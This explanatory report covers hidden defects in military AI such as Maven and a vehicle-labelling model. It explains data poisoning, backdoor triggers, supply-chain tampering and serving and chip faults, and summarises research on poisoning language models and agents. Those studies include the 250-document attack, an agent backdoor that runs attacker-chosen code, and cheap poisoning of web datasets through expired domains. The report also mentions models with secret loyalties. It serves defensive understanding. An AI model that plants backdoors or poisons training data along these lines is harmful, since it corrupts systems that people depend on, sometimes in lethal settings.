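# Hidden Flaws, Corruption and Infiltration in AI Systems Built Before a War, and How They Are Found

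## What can be wrong with an AI system built before a war

Armed forces usually buy and test their artificial intelligence (AI) systems in peacetime and come to depend on them in war. A system can pass its acceptance tests, work well for years, and still have a defect that only war exposes. Its developers may have left an error in its code or a gap in what it learned. Its data may be wrong. An adversary may have planted a hidden behaviour in it, or tampered with it through a supplier, a chip or an employee. To find such defects before a war starts, investigators use methods from machine learning, computer security and weapons testing.

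### What armed forces use AI for

The best documented military AI is the Maven Smart System, a US platform developed by Palantir that shows intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps on one screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models search live video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can then select a target, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help analysts ask questions about the same material and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that after a strike Maven can also review the damage assessments and produce a new target list within minutes.

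Pentagon officials said at a conference that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, and that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven also processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Homeland Security News Wire). *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that AI has also been used in operations in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela.

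Many of these figures come from the officials who run the programme, and other evidence is less favourable. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm. Tech Brew reported that in US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly only about 60% of the time, though CSIS describes large improvements since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration in which a 20-person Army team did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The smaller team probably means that fewer people look at each label before someone acts on it.

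### How engineers build a system, and where defects enter

*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a model that takes an image and returns a label such as jeep, truck or tank, or a label for no vehicle. This is a simpler example than Maven, which is too large and too secret to work through here. Suppose a defence ministry buys such a model in peacetime to label vehicles in drone video for a commander.

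Engineers start by gathering pictures, which people then label. The pictures may be too few or too similar (all taken in summer, for example), some labels may be wrong, and anyone who supplies pictures could slip in a few of their own.

Training comes next. To the model an image is a grid of numbers, which passes through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. The last layer yields a score for each label, perhaps 0.91 for tank and 0.06 for truck. At first the weights are random and the scores worthless. The training program measures the error $L$ on a batch of labelled pictures and moves each weight $w$ a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

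$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. After many such steps, the weights hold everything the model has learned. The formula has no term for whether a label is correct, so a picture of a tank that someone deliberately labelled "truck" changes the weights just as a correct example does. This is why data poisoning, which means putting material in training data to change what a model learns, can work.

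Large models are trained in two stages. Pretraining, the first and far larger stage, uses broad data, often from the open web, and gives the model general abilities. Fine-tuning, a smaller stage, adapts the model to a task. Grossman and Goldman note that pretraining the largest models takes very large computing facilities, while fine-tuning takes much more modest ones. A ministry may therefore fine-tune a model that somebody else pretrained, and the resulting system inherits any flaws from pretraining.

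Pretraining and fine-tuning are open to different attackers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne 2026) explains that an outsider can poison pretraining data by publishing material where developers will collect it, but cannot control whether the developers' filters remove it. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers that the paper cites, 250 documents were enough to poison a model. Fine-tuning data come mostly from private sources, so the attacker usually needs an insider, who can study the filters first.

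The finished weights are stored in a file, and an intruder with the right access can replace it with a doctored one. Serving software loads the weights, prepares each video frame, runs the arithmetic, compares the score with a threshold and draws the box on the screen. This software can have bugs like any other. For example, if a programmer sets the threshold too high, the system will leave real tanks unmarked even if the weights are good. Chips do the arithmetic, and the buyer has to trust whoever designed, made and shipped them.

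The last possible flaw is in the live data. Even a flawless model can give a wrong answer if it receives a false sensor feed or an old map. Maven's deployment at US Central Command drew on 179 separate sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Grossman and Goldman warn that an adversary can attack every step of the process.

### Four kinds of defect

If a tank is in front of the drone but the commander's screen reads "truck", the error could have come about in quite different ways.

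The model may simply be bad at recognizing some tanks. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A model trained on summer pictures, for example, may miss a tank in winter camouflage. More capable systems can fail in the same way when making decisions. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives the example of a system that was rewarded in training for decisions that fit existing doctrine and then does poorly against an enemy who fights irregularly. Accidental flaws tend to show up under visible conditions, such as snow, smoke or an odd camera angle, so testers who think to try those conditions can reproduce the failure.

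In September 2026, CNN reported an accident of this sort. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had AI turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which other officers took for a normal one. Armed personnel were preparing to board, with aircraft already in the air, when a closer look at the report stopped the operation. The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, and CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst had used. Neither account suggests tampering, but an outsider could not tell from the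 wrong report alone whether there had been any.

Corrupted data are a second possible cause of failure. If people mislabelled one type of tank throughout the training pictures, the model will misidentify that type in any weather, with high confidence scores. If the live data are corrupted, the model may be working as its makers intended, but on false or outdated information. The US strike of 28 February 2026 on a primary school in Minab, Iran, which killed over 170 people, may be an example. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that intelligence maps still failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. According to the same assessment, the site reached an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Klare regards AI's part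 in the strike as unclear.

An adversary may also have planted the error. A backdoor, or trojan, is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, works on finding backdoors through its TrojAI programme. Its *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing but treats anyone with a certain military patch as a civilian. In the vehicle model, the trigger could be a painted marking. The model could label tanks correctly for years, even in snow and smoke, and its output would give no sign of the backdoor until a tank with the marking appeared.

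Unlike the other three categories, infiltration of the supply chain is a way for flaws to get into a system. Someone replaces the weights file, alters a piece of serving software, tampers with a chip or recruits an engineer, and the result can be a backdoor, a general loss of accuracy, or a system that stops working on a chosen day. The outward sign, if there is one, is that the running system behaves differently from the one the ministry tested, as when accuracy shifts after an update that should have changed nothing. The categories overlap, since data poisoning both corrupts data and can plant behaviour, but they are worth separating because a check that finds one can be useless for finding another.

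### Why nobody can read the weights like code

The owner of the vehicle model can read every one of its weights without learning whether it contains a backdoor. If the model were conventional software, an auditor who read the code carefully would find the instruction to count a vehicle with a certain marking as a truck. A trained model has no such instruction. Its rule for "tank" is the combined effect of a vast number of weights, many of which also help it recognise jeeps, trucks and empty fields, and a backdoor is a further adjustment spread over the same weights.

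Banerjee and Aarne write that security software can flag modified code, whereas poisoned data become part of the learned behaviour and may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. Auditors can still read the serving software line by line. They can also detect crude interference with the weights, because an attacker who sets weights to zero leaves the zeros behind, and one who adds random noise makes the error jump above the values that developers recorded when they saved earlier versions. A change made through training is hard to detect by inspection, because it came from the same process that taught the model everything else.

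### Sabotage and subversion

Information security has three main aims. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted, and availability that a system works when people need it. A thief who copies the vehicle model's weights breaches confidentiality, an intruder who alters them breaches integrity, and an attacker who knocks out the data centre breaches availability. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity receives the least attention of the three. Companies already work to prevent outages because they lose money as soon as one starts, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft. Their definition of integrity covers secret or unauthorised changes but not honest mistakes, even though the commander sees the same wrong label in either case.

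Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. A saboteur might lower the vehicle model's overall accuracy from 95% to 80%, which ordinary performance tests would catch. A subverted model keeps its 95% accuracy and mislabels only the tanks that the attacker wants hidden. Banerjee and Aarne also count it as subversion when a drone works normally until it sees a certain marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage. The enemy would control when this happens, though it would look like a malfunction to the drone's crew.

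Banerjee and Aarne grade subversion by how hard it is to find. A consistent political slant is the easiest to find, since evaluators can bring it out by asking about sensitive subjects repeatedly. Backdoors are harder. A secret loyalty, a planted disposition to covertly advance a particular person's or group's interests without any fixed trigger, would be the hardest. A vehicle labeller is too simple to have a secret loyalty, but a language model that drafts a commander's options could more plausibly have one. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models still lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might acquire them in the near future.

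They also thought sabotage by states was unlikely for now, partly because AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development. They expected this to change as AI became central to the weapons themselves. Their premise may still hold after the Iran war, since Maven selects targets and does not design weapons, but the change they expected looks much closer.

### What peace hides

A test score is an average over the pictures that testers happen to have. In an invented example, the vehicle model correctly labels 96% of ordinary vehicles but only 30% of those in smoke, under nets or half burnt out. If such vehicles make up 1% of the test set, the overall score is 0.99 × 96 + 0.01 × 30, or about 95%, and the ministry signs the contract. If they make up half of what the drone films in war, the same model scores 63%.

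Testers can stage smoke and nets but not tactics they haven't thought of, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that irregular tactics are by definition difficult to anticipate in training data. Grossman and Goldman call the lack of large amounts of good data on warfighting a fundamental limitation. A country at peace has no archive of its own like the one Ukraine has built by fighting. One nonprofit there has collected over 2 million hours of battlefield drone footage since 2022, and developers used it to retrain targeting models, according to the Fox News opinion piece *AI is making huge changes in how wars are fought*.

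A backdoor is designed to stay hidden in testing and make the system fail in war. IARPA explains that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or occur in the world only when the adversary wants to manipulate the system. Suppose the trigger is a painted marking that appears by chance in one of every 100,000 peacetime pictures. A test on 10,000 random pictures would have just under a 10% chance of including the marking at all. Even if it did, the resulting mistake would be hard to notice among the roughly 500 that a model with 95% accuracy makes anyway.

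The adversary also has reasons to wait. Banerjee and Aarne observe that even states have a limited stock of undisclosed software flaws to exploit and may not want to waste them on minor targets. They add that exposure brings diplomatic harm and a risk of retaliation. Their point is about choosing targets, but it also applies to timing. An attack in peacetime gives the defender months to find and repair the cause, while the same attack on the first day of a war may affect the outcome. Years of faultless service are therefore weak evidence that a system is clean.

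Combat experience solves only part of this problem. Maven's use against Iran exposed it to real targets and to analysts under pressure, which probably reveals accidental flaws better than any test range. But that use gives almost no evidence about whether a third state has planted a trigger that it is saving for a war of its own.

War also changes a system after it has passed its tests. Maven's user base doubled within months of the first strikes. Until October 2026, the Marine Corps' licence limited Maven to specific commands on one secret network. Terrill reports that under the new licence every command, including the reserves, can use it through any applicable network.

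## Flaws nobody planted

### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* put the number of wounded at 97. A nearby Patriot air-defence battery never fired because of a rounding error in its software, which used no machine learning.

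*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, explains how the battery worked. When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be a moment later and checked only that part of the sky, called the "range gate". If the object appeared there, the system treated it as a Scud. The prediction used the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so it depended on the clock.

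The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To get seconds, the computer had to multiply the count by 1/10. In binary, 1/10 never ends (0.000110011001100...), just as 1/3 never ends in decimal. The computer had room for only 24 bits and cut off the rest. According to *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, a University of Toronto web page, this made every tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

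$$100 \times 3600 \times 10 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

According to GAO, that error moved the range gate 687 metres away from the Scud. After one hour of running, the shift would have been 7 metres.

GAO's explanation is incomplete. The clock lost only about one part in a million. If the computer had used the same slow clock for both ends of a one-second interval, the interval would have been wrong by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about 2 millimetres. *Disasters due to rounding error*, a University of Texas page, traces the fault to subtracting one converted time from another, and cites a 1992 article by Robert Skeel for a full account. For the full 0.34-second error to remain after that subtraction, only one of the two times can have included it.

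The error had done little harm before because nobody had used the Patriot in this way. Its designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. The same arithmetic gives a shift of about 9 metres for an aircraft at that speed after four hours of running. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place and ran for days, against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

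The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data that showed the gate shifting by 20% after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so a Patriot would reach 50%, the point at which it loses its target, after about 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed that other units did not run their systems for 8 hours at a stretch. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Switching a battery off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because it took time to arrange transport in a war.

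The warning came from Israel because the Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to use external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other such problems. A similar test before the war would have exposed the clock error within a day, but nobody had expected a battery to run that long.

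The fault was easy to understand once people knew where to look. GAO's auditors examined the machine instructions that caused it and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. The software around an AI model can be inspected in the same way, but finding the faulty line can be much harder.

### Bugs in serving software

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs worsened the answers some users got from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to the systems that run the models. Although this is a company's account of its own failure, it is unusually detailed.

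The first bug mistakenly sent some requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. From 5 August this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Because the routing tended to keep each user on the same server, some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

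The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, AI chips designed by Google. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

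The third bug dates back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token. They put in a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision, since some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. For example, token probabilities of 0.4003 and 0.4008 both round to 0.4004 in the 16-bit format that Anthropic used, so the tokens tie, while at 32 bits the second ranks higher. When two operations rank the tokens differently, the most probable one can be dropped.

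In late August 2025 the engineers deployed a proper fix and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests in a batch. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on the debugging tools could change the result. When engineers ran the code on ordinary processors, it worked correctly.

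Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups of users first, which should have caught such problems. The evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a stray token may not spoil the final answer that a benchmark scores. The results were also noisy, so a small decline was hard to tell from chance. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates.

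Users noticed the problems first and began to complain in early August. The company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Engineers rolled back the faulty setting on 2 September and deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, a month after that bug had appeared. They rolled back the third change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after further complaints. They also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they had never reproduced the bug there.

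If a defence ministry's vehicle-labelling model had such a bug, the ministry could compare its weights file bit by bit with the one it had accepted and find nothing wrong. Testing the model on a laboratory computer might not help either, since the compiler bug appeared only on one type of chip. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. The ministry could similarly send pictures with known labels through its live system at regular intervals. It would need this check more than Anthropic does, because it could not count on millions of users to complain. A soldier would notice a Thai word in an English summary, but he cannot report a missing box around a tank he doesn't know is there.

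### Chips that give wrong answers

A chip can get a calculation wrong even if the code and the weights are correct. A failing chip usually crashes or reports an error, but in silent data corruption it returns a wrong result and keeps running, and the software receives no error signal. The cause may be a tiny manufacturing defect or wear, and the chip may fail only on certain operations or only when it is hot.

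How much harm this does depends on which bit is wrong. The vehicle model's score of 0.91 for "tank" is stored as a standard 32-bit number. If the last bit flips, the score changes by less than a ten-millionth, which is too little to matter. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the score becomes about 3 × 10³⁸, which a simple range check would catch. But if the first bit of the fraction flips, the score becomes 0.66, which is within the normal range, and the tank goes unmarked if the software draws a box only above 0.7.

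A chip's miscalculation may spoil a single answer when a model is in use, but during training it can have a lasting effect. Developers train large models on many chips at once. Each chip calculates changes to the weights from its share of the data, and the system combines the results and applies them to every copy of the model, so one chip's miscalculation affects all the copies. A large miscalculation can make the training error jump, in which case engineers can go back to an earlier saved version. A small one may look like normal variation between batches. Later training may correct it, or it may remain in the weights the developer delivers.

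The direct way to catch a bad chip is to repeat the same calculation on another chip and compare the results. Doing this for everything would double the amount of computing, so it makes more sense to run test calculations with known answers from time to time, though these can miss a chip that fails only occasionally. Comparing two chips works only if they don't share the fault. Two healthy TPUs running Anthropic's faulty compiled code could have agreed on the same wrong answer, and exposing the error took a different kind of processor. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the chip was defective or someone had tampered with it.

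### Shortcuts and natural trojans

A model can also learn the wrong thing when its training data is correct and its chips work properly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, gives the example of a model trained on pictures in which cows always stand on grass. The model can learn to associate cows with grass.

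Suppose the ministry's contractor collects 1,000 pictures of tanks, 950 of them on muddy tracks, and 1,000 pictures of trucks, 950 of them on paved roads. A model that classified the pictures using only the ground would be right 95% of the time. Training may produce such a model because mud is easier to recognise than the shape of a turret. If the contractor sets aside some of the same pictures as a test, the test will have the same proportion of muddy tanks, and the model will score 95% there as well. When the war starts and the tanks drive down a motorway, such a model would classify them all as trucks.

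A real model would probably learn to rely on both the ground and the vehicle, which makes the flaw harder to see. It might label most tanks on roads correctly and fail only when the turret is partly hidden. Testers can separate the two effects by changing one thing at a time, for instance by showing the same tank on mud and on tarmac. But they have to suspect the ground first, and a large set of pictures contains many other details that happen to go with tanks, such as the time of day, the camera or the unit photographed.

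Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans because an adversary can potentially exploit them in the same way as planted ones. Like a backdoor, a natural trojan has a trigger, but nobody planted it. An adversary has to discover the trigger, perhaps by studying a similar model, but doesn't need access to the ministry's data, suppliers or staff.

The TrojAI teams studied these weaknesses in image models by looking for likely candidates and probing them with patch attacks. Testers place a small piece of image on many pictures and see whether the model changes its answer. If one patch makes the model label tanks as trucks in picture after picture, the model is giving that patch far too much weight. The teams also studied natural trojans in large language models, where the equivalent of a patch would be a piece of text.

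Reese and colleagues write that models can "often" develop such vulnerabilities on their own. A patch that reliably changes the label proves that the model has a weakness, but that weakness could come from a poisoned training set or from a contractor who took all the tank pictures on one rainy afternoon. For the same reason, a scanner that looks for backdoors can flag a model nobody tampered with. Records of where the data came from may help establish who is to blame, but they cannot show that the model is sound, since a natural trojan can arise even when every record is in order.

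The TrojAI teams found that some of their methods for detecting planted trojans could also help find and fix accidental flaws. The ministry still has a reason to find out whether a flaw was planted, because a planted flaw makes everything else from the same supplier suspect. If the flaw was accidental, the ministry needs better pictures.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

A language model can make a mistake look like knowledge. A chatbot's false claim about nuclear weapons parts on a Chinese ship, described earlier, nearly led to an armed boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, writing that the report circulated across the US military in the spring and immediately caused alarm. All later accounts rest on this story. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, the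 Hawaii headquarters that supplied the information about the ship's manifest, did not respond to CNN's questions, according to Hindustan Times.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, the usual word for a confident statement that a language model has made up. That is plausible, but the public facts don't establish it. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear parts, misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest, or relied on a false statement in one of its sources, and each error would need a different fix.

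The analyst's second use of AI, to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, probably did as much damage as the first. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. An officer reading a chatbot's answer may ask where a claim comes from, but in the standard format the same claim looks like one that a trained analyst has checked. Officials learned only shortly before the planned operation that AI had helped to produce the report.

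Buying a government version of the chatbot might not have prevented this. Speaking generally, a former senior US official said internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, according to Ynetnews. A better safeguard would be a rule requiring any report written with AI to be labeled as such and to link each important claim to the original intelligence. A reader could then have compared the words "nuclear weapons" with the manifest before any aircraft took off.

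The US military has no single standard for checking what AI systems produce, officials told CNN, and its departments use different systems under different safety rules. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. Under its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to give about 3 million military and civilian staff access to AI tools. If the only protection is that somebody becomes suspicious in time, it will weaken as more people use these tools and decisions get faster.

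## Corrupted data, in training and in use

Corrupted data can reach a model during training, when it changes the model's weights, or after deployment, when it changes only the model's inputs. Checking the training data cannot reveal corruption after deployment, such as a false sensor feed.

### How a few examples can change a model

Suppose one weight $w$ in the vehicle-labelling model responds only to a painted marking and adds to the score for "truck". Its input $x$ is 1 if the marking is in the picture and 0 if it is not. With the usual measure of error, one picture pushes this weight by an amount that depends on

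$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - y)\,x$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to "truck", and $y$ is 1 if the label says "truck" and 0 otherwise. A picture without the marking has $x = 0$, so it leaves $w$ where it was, and a million such pictures do the same. A picture of a tank with the marking and the false label "truck" has $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. If the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.02, the result is −0.98, close to the largest push possible. A few such pictures raise $w$ until the marking alone produces the answer "truck". After that $p$ is near 1 and the pushes fade.

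In a real network each weight serves many purposes, so training on clean pictures does weaken what the network learned from corrupted ones a little. But a rare pattern that always comes before the same output is easy to learn, because almost nothing else in the data contradicts it. Learning it also barely changes how the network handles other pictures, since the weights that respond to the pattern have little effect when it is absent.

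### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK government's AI Security Institute collaborated on the study. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the AI Security Institute, calls it the largest study of data poisoning to date.

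The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, or weights. In the main runs, each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much data and on twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and ran every combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times.

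The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to write gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. Researchers can measure this right after pretraining, whereas many other planted behaviours appear only after fine-tuning. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it 300 excerpts, each with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is roughly one divided by the probability of a typical token, so text whose tokens each had a 1-in-20 chance has a perplexity of 20. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

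The attack failed at all four model sizes with 100 documents but worked at all four with 250, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500 documents, the results were nearly the same across the four sizes. The models wrote normally without the trigger.

An average poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

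In the smallest model, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. If an attack always needed that share, it would take about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model and about 208,000 to poison a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. If 250 are enough at any size, the attacker's work stays the same as models grow, while the defender has to search more training data for the same few documents. Filters would also have to be nearly perfect, because an attacker who publishes 25,000 documents can expect 250 to get past a filter that removes 99%.

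Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it seems, because their main difficulty is getting any particular page into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. The study gives some reason to doubt that one longer page can fully replace several separate ones. When many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate updates.

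That finding comes from further runs with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The team varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples.

The same held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages when given a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. A contractor who supplies a small part of a ministry's fine-tuning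 data could therefore be a serious risk.

The order of the examples and the training settings also mattered. Training Llama on many clean examples after all the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed fell from 90 to 20 when the team made the training steps 16 times larger. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour under one set of conditions.

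Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they planted only simple behaviours in models of at most 13 billion parameters, and that they did not establish whether such backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a small test, they cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30% with 100 corrective examples. But those examples directly targeted the planted behaviour by showing the model answering German questions in English. A developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to include them.

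### Survival through later training

In an earlier experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data as chatbots. Three of the four attacks survived the fine-tuning. They made the models write gibberish, reveal the private text in a prompt, or prefer one product or false fact over another. The fourth, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not survive. The gibberish attack survived even when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, which is about a million tokens, or only about two and a half times the 420,000 in the 250-document study.

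Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 250-document experiment on a model above 13 billion parameters. The studies of 2026 used smaller models and planted more difficult behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three stages of clean training. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

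With 0.1% of the data poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The smallest agent, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the larger agent's rate was only 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. This effect was far weaker than in the 250-document study, despite ten times as many documents, although the behaviour was more complex and had to survive more training. Even 1.4% could be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on average and the clean one scored 58.3%.

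*SilentCall* (2026), which poisoned agents during fine-tuning, also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was higher than in the 2025 study. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The evidence so far supports a roughly constant number for a given behaviour and training method, but that number varies a lot between behaviours.

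Adding clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled digits from the other classes. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the share rose to 60.5%.

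A simple model shows how this can happen. The score for "7" is $a + b$, where $a$ comes from the digit's shape and $b$ from the patch. The low digits and the patch always occur together in the poisoned pictures, so training on these pictures can fix the sum but not $a$ and $b$ separately. Adding clean pictures of the same digits with the right labels forces $a$ towards zero, so $b$ has to make up the whole sum. Similarly, a language model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers showed no visible effect, but with 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German on 72% of the prompts that contained the trigger name.

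An auditor who trains a test model on one supplier's batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong and approve a batch that plants a backdoor once the ministry mixes it with other suppliers' data. The effect does not always occur. It depends on clean data that closely resemble the poisoned data, and one of the models Clarke and colleagues tested learned the behaviour from a large enough poisoned set alone.

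Percentages still matter for cruder sabotage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned text worsens a model's general ability to predict clean text. The loss $\Delta$ grew with the poisoned share $\epsilon$ roughly as

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Under this rule, a fixed number of bad documents does less and less general damage as the clean data around them grow. An attacker who wants to make a large model worse at everything needs a lot of poison, and the damage would probably show in ordinary tests.

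### Getting poison into the data

All these experiments began with the poison already in the training set. An outsider has to put it there, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this could be cheap. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. When a web domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million pictures.

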